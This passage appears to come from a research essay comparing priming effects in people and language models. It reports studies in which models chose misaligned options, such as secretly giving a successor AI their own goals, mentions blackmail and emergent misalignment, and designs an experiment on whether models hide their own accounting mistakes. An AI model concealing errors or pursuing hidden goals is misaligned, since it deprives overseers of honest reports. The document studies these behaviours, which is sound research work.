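| Accidental | The model has learned a pattern that isn't really in its training text | The network and the training text |

The usual explanation in people is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Only one version of the mechanistic explanation resembles this, and the ratings alone can't show whether that version is correct.

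When a model shows a discredited priming effect, that is not evidence that the effect occurs in humans. Suppose a model receives a list of words about old age and then writes a scene in which a student walks slowly down a corridor. That would show that old age and slowness are associated in text, which nobody doubts. It would add nothing to Doyen's sensor measurements of how students walk. The model may even have learned the original claim from psychology textbooks.

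The result would count against an analogy between people and models, because the model would show an effect that people lack. The analogy gains support when people and models match in which cues affect them and which don't. The passage about a structured or random natural event is better support, because it affected neither GPT-3.5 nor the people in a large replication, but it is only one case.

### Language models as laboratory mice

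Griffin and colleagues propose using language models to study how people respond to influence, much as drug researchers use mice. Unlike mice, models don't share an evolutionary history with people, but they learn from the language that people produce. The team's model experiments also cost less, at a few hundred dollars compared with a few thousand for the human test of illusory truth. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity and, in principle, change its training data, neither of which they can easily do with people.

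The illusory truth experiment is the proposal's best evidence. Griffin's team described the results with the formula

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

where r is a statement's average truth rating without earlier exposure and r′ is its rating after exposure. The offset was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for the model, and the tilt was −0.15 and −0.18. A statement that people would have rated 2 therefore rose by about 0.49 points, but one they would have rated 5 rose by only 0.04. For the model, the increases were about 0.81 and 0.27.

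In both people and the model, earlier exposure didn't raise ratings of interest, cheerfulness or importance. It also had no effect on truth ratings when the earlier task had been to rate truth. A model that raised every rating after repetition would not have shown this pattern. But the model matched people much less closely on individual statements. On average, it rated "Spiders have exactly six legs" as definitely true, while people gave the statement 2 out of 6.

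Griffin and colleagues also simulated an experiment by Bos and colleagues, in which 7,286 people from 15 countries read one of four versions of a news article about falling purchasing power. The versions blamed politicians, immigrants, both or neither. Bos's team had expected blame to make the article more persuasive, but blaming immigrants made it less persuasive, both in the experiment and in the model's simulation.

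Griffin's team compared 12 framing effects in people and the model. Three were significant and in the same direction in both, four were significant in neither, two appeared only in people, and three appeared only in the model. The shared effects were 4 to 8 times as large in the model. The model also did not reproduce the finding that blame moved people to act more if they felt that society had treated them unfairly. This is a serious gap because researchers who study influence need to know who is susceptible as well as which message works best on average.

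*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), a larger study of media experiments, has the same weakness. Its simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76 percent) but only 27 percent of interactions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) adds that models don't react as people do to small wording changes that alter meaning.

A more modest version of the proposal uses models to decide what to test in people. Saynova and colleagues suggest that a model's results could help justify a human replication. Hullman and colleagues consider using models to rank interventions, or to choose which old findings to test again, but warn that these rankings are less precise than they look. They suggest that laboratories report both how they used models and what the human studies later found, so that others can learn how far to trust the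 rankings.

The most convincing evidence for the proposal would be a record of correct predictions about new messages. Researchers would publish a model's predictions for a large set of messages, including some they expected to fail, before collecting human data. The model should outperform both human forecasters and a simple rule such as "every message works". For incidental cues, it would also have to show no effect where people show none. Cui's team found significant results in models for most of the main effects that were not significant in people, which suggests that models may fail this test.

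Even if the proposal succeeded, it would support inferences from models to people. Using people as stand-ins for models makes much less sense, because testing the model itself is usually faster and cheaper.

### Heuristics carried by language

Suri's team suggests instead that language itself may carry some human heuristics, mental shortcuts that can lead to errors. They asked people and ChatGPT to think of a random number and then estimate how many books a bartender in Memphis owned. When the random number had to be between 10 and 20, people guessed 22.5 books on average and ChatGPT guessed 20.8. When it had to be between 100 and 200, the averages were 80.5 for people and 106 for ChatGPT.

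They also described a medicine that had been tested on 100 patients. People rated it 5.2 out of 7 when the description said that 70 patients had improved, and 4.6 when it said that 30 had not. ChatGPT rated it 5 in every trial with the positive description and 4 in every trial with the negative one.

Psychologists usually explain these effects by processes such as loss aversion (a stronger response to losses than to equal gains) or a wish to save effort. Suri and colleagues assume that ChatGPT has neither. They argue that if patterns in language are enough to produce the effects in a model, these patterns may also contribute to the effects in people.

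The argument is reasonable, but a process that is enough to produce an effect in a model may play no part in people. Suri and colleagues accept that in people, wording may only trigger other processes, such as effort-saving, that produce the effect. They also consider that the model may have learned abstract concepts similar to those that drive human decisions.

Framing effects seem to disappear when people read a problem in a foreign language. The usual explanation is that a foreign language creates emotional distance, but Suri's team suggests that people may instead have weaker verbal associations in it. To separate these explanations, researchers could measure how strongly particular wordings are associated with good or bad outcomes in each language, and predict which should have the largest effects on native speakers. They could also test people with pictures or physical objects. If the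 effects were just as strong without words, language would be an unlikely cause.

Support for this idea wouldn't be evidence for behavioral priming, because Suri's tasks asked for a judgment about information in the question, and behavioral priming concerns effects on a later, unrelated act.

### From a prompt to training

The remaining argument concerns models alone:

1. Framing in a prompt changes a model's behavior.
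2. Text has the same effect in training as in a prompt.
3. Therefore, the same text in training would change the model's behavior too.

The first premise is true for some models and framings, but there are good reasons to doubt the second. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave models matched information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. The models often generalized more flexibly from the prompt. After fine-tuning, for example, they sometimes failed to reverse a relation they had learned.

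*Alignment Pretraining* tested the effect of training directly. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose harmful actions in one model's documents and good actions in the other's. For other models, the researchers added such documents only near the end of training.

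Each model answered 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or, secretly, its own. Some questions were based on articles and described situations that also appeared in the synthetic documents, while others were based on a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned option.

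| Text about AI in training | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned AIs added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Aligned AIs added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

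Random guessing would produce 50 percent, so the 51 percent result is weak evidence that harmful examples made the model prefer misaligned actions. The 74 percent result is much stronger evidence. The filter also removed neutral and positive text about AI, so the drop to 31 percent doesn't isolate the effect of negative text. The clearest finding is that adding good examples helped substantially, including on the textbook questions.

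Post-training reduced most of these differences without removing them. The model trained on good examples throughout still chose the misaligned option much less often than the ordinary model. The model trained on harmful examples throughout now also chose it less often than the ordinary model, but the model trained on harmful examples only at the end still chose it more often. The paper suggests that learning about bad behavior early may make that behavior easier for post-training to correct.

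The documents were absent during the test, so they could affect the answers only through the weights, which no prompt experiment could have shown. The researchers also controlled which documents each model was trained on, so the comparison is much better evidence of cause than a resemblance between a model's behavior and old science fiction.

The results still have important limits. The researchers trained each version only once, the models were far smaller than current frontier systems, and choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a long task. Stories about well-behaved AIs, including rewritten classic novels, worked much less well than documents about the situations in the test. Learning from good examples also didn't protect models from emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained them on harmful advice.

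Training and prompts may also interact. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes role-play as one possible mechanism, similar to the story explanation Kutasov's team suggested for blackmail. Some results from *Alignment Pretraining* fit this idea. After post-training, telling the ordinary model that it was an AI assistant raised its rate of misaligned answers to textbook questions from 29 to 39 percent. The same sentence raised the filtered model's rate only from 25 to 26 percent. But it made no difference to the model that had learned from harmful examples throughout, which role-play doesn't easily explain.

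Later work shows how much the effect depends on subsequent training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to about 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes. In some documents the dispatchers followed a charter of rules, and in others they maximized profit. The team then fine-tuned the models on examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later led to different choices, one model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

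That figure fell to 13 percent when 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples were replaced with ones that favored profit, even though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, the effects survived general post-training and later training on code and multiple-choice questions. One explanation is that effects from early text can survive later training on other subjects but not on direct counterexamples. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of frontier companies.

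### An experiment on AI-related framing

The methods of human exposure research are more useful for studying models than its predictions are. They include distinguishing between kinds of priming, testing how quickly effects fade, and guarding against false positives. Researchers could use them to test whether a news story about a deceptive AI makes a model more likely to hide its own mistakes.

Suppose a model prepares a company's accounts and finds that a figure it sent last week was wrong. It can send a correction, or send the new accounts without mentioning the mistake. Its context also includes a news digest that has nothing to do with the accounts. One story in the digest varies:

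| | Dishonest | Honest | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| About an AI | An AI system hides a fault from its makers | An AI system reports a fault to its makers | A company installs an AI system |
| About a person | An engineer hides a fault from her employer | An engineer reports a fault to her employer | A company hires an engineer |

The neutral stories show whether dishonest stories increase concealment or honest ones reduce it. The stories about people show whether any effect is specific to AI. If the dishonest AI story raised concealment by 12 percentage points over the neutral AI story, and the dishonest engineer story raised it by 6 points over the neutral engineer story, only the remaining 6 points would be specific to AI.

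The experiment should measure three things separately. A higher probability of words such as "conceal" in an unrelated sentence would show that the model processes related words more easily. The decision to send a correction would show whether its behavior changed. Researchers could also ask the model whether the situation looks like real work, a test or a story, which would give some evidence about what it infers. They should ask this in separate runs, because asking before the decision could change it.

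To test whether the effect fades with distance, researchers could place the digest immediately before the task, 2,000 tokens before it, or 20,000 tokens before it. They should keep the total context length fixed, because if they added text to increase the distance, they couldn't separate the effect of distance from that of competing material.

The experiment also needs many stories and tasks. With 60 stories of each kind and 30 versions of the accounting task, running every combination once would take 1,800 runs per kind of story at each distance. Suppose the model hides the mistake about 30 percent of the time, and results vary by about 5 percentage points between stories and between tasks. The experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an AI-specific effect of about 8 points at any one distance. With only one story of each kind and one task, the same number of runs could reliably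 detect an effect that generalizes beyond those materials only if it were at least about 35 points.

A pilot study should check that concealment is neither very rare nor almost universal. Before the main experiment, the researchers should preregister the models, temperature, materials, main comparison and rules for excluding runs. They should publish every result, including null results, in percentage points with its confidence interval. An interval from −2 to 3 points would rule out a large effect, but one from −15 to 20 would not.

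The same materials could test whether effects seen with prompts also appear with training. Researchers would train copies of a model on different sets of stories, give every copy the same post-training, and run the accounting task with no news digest in the context.
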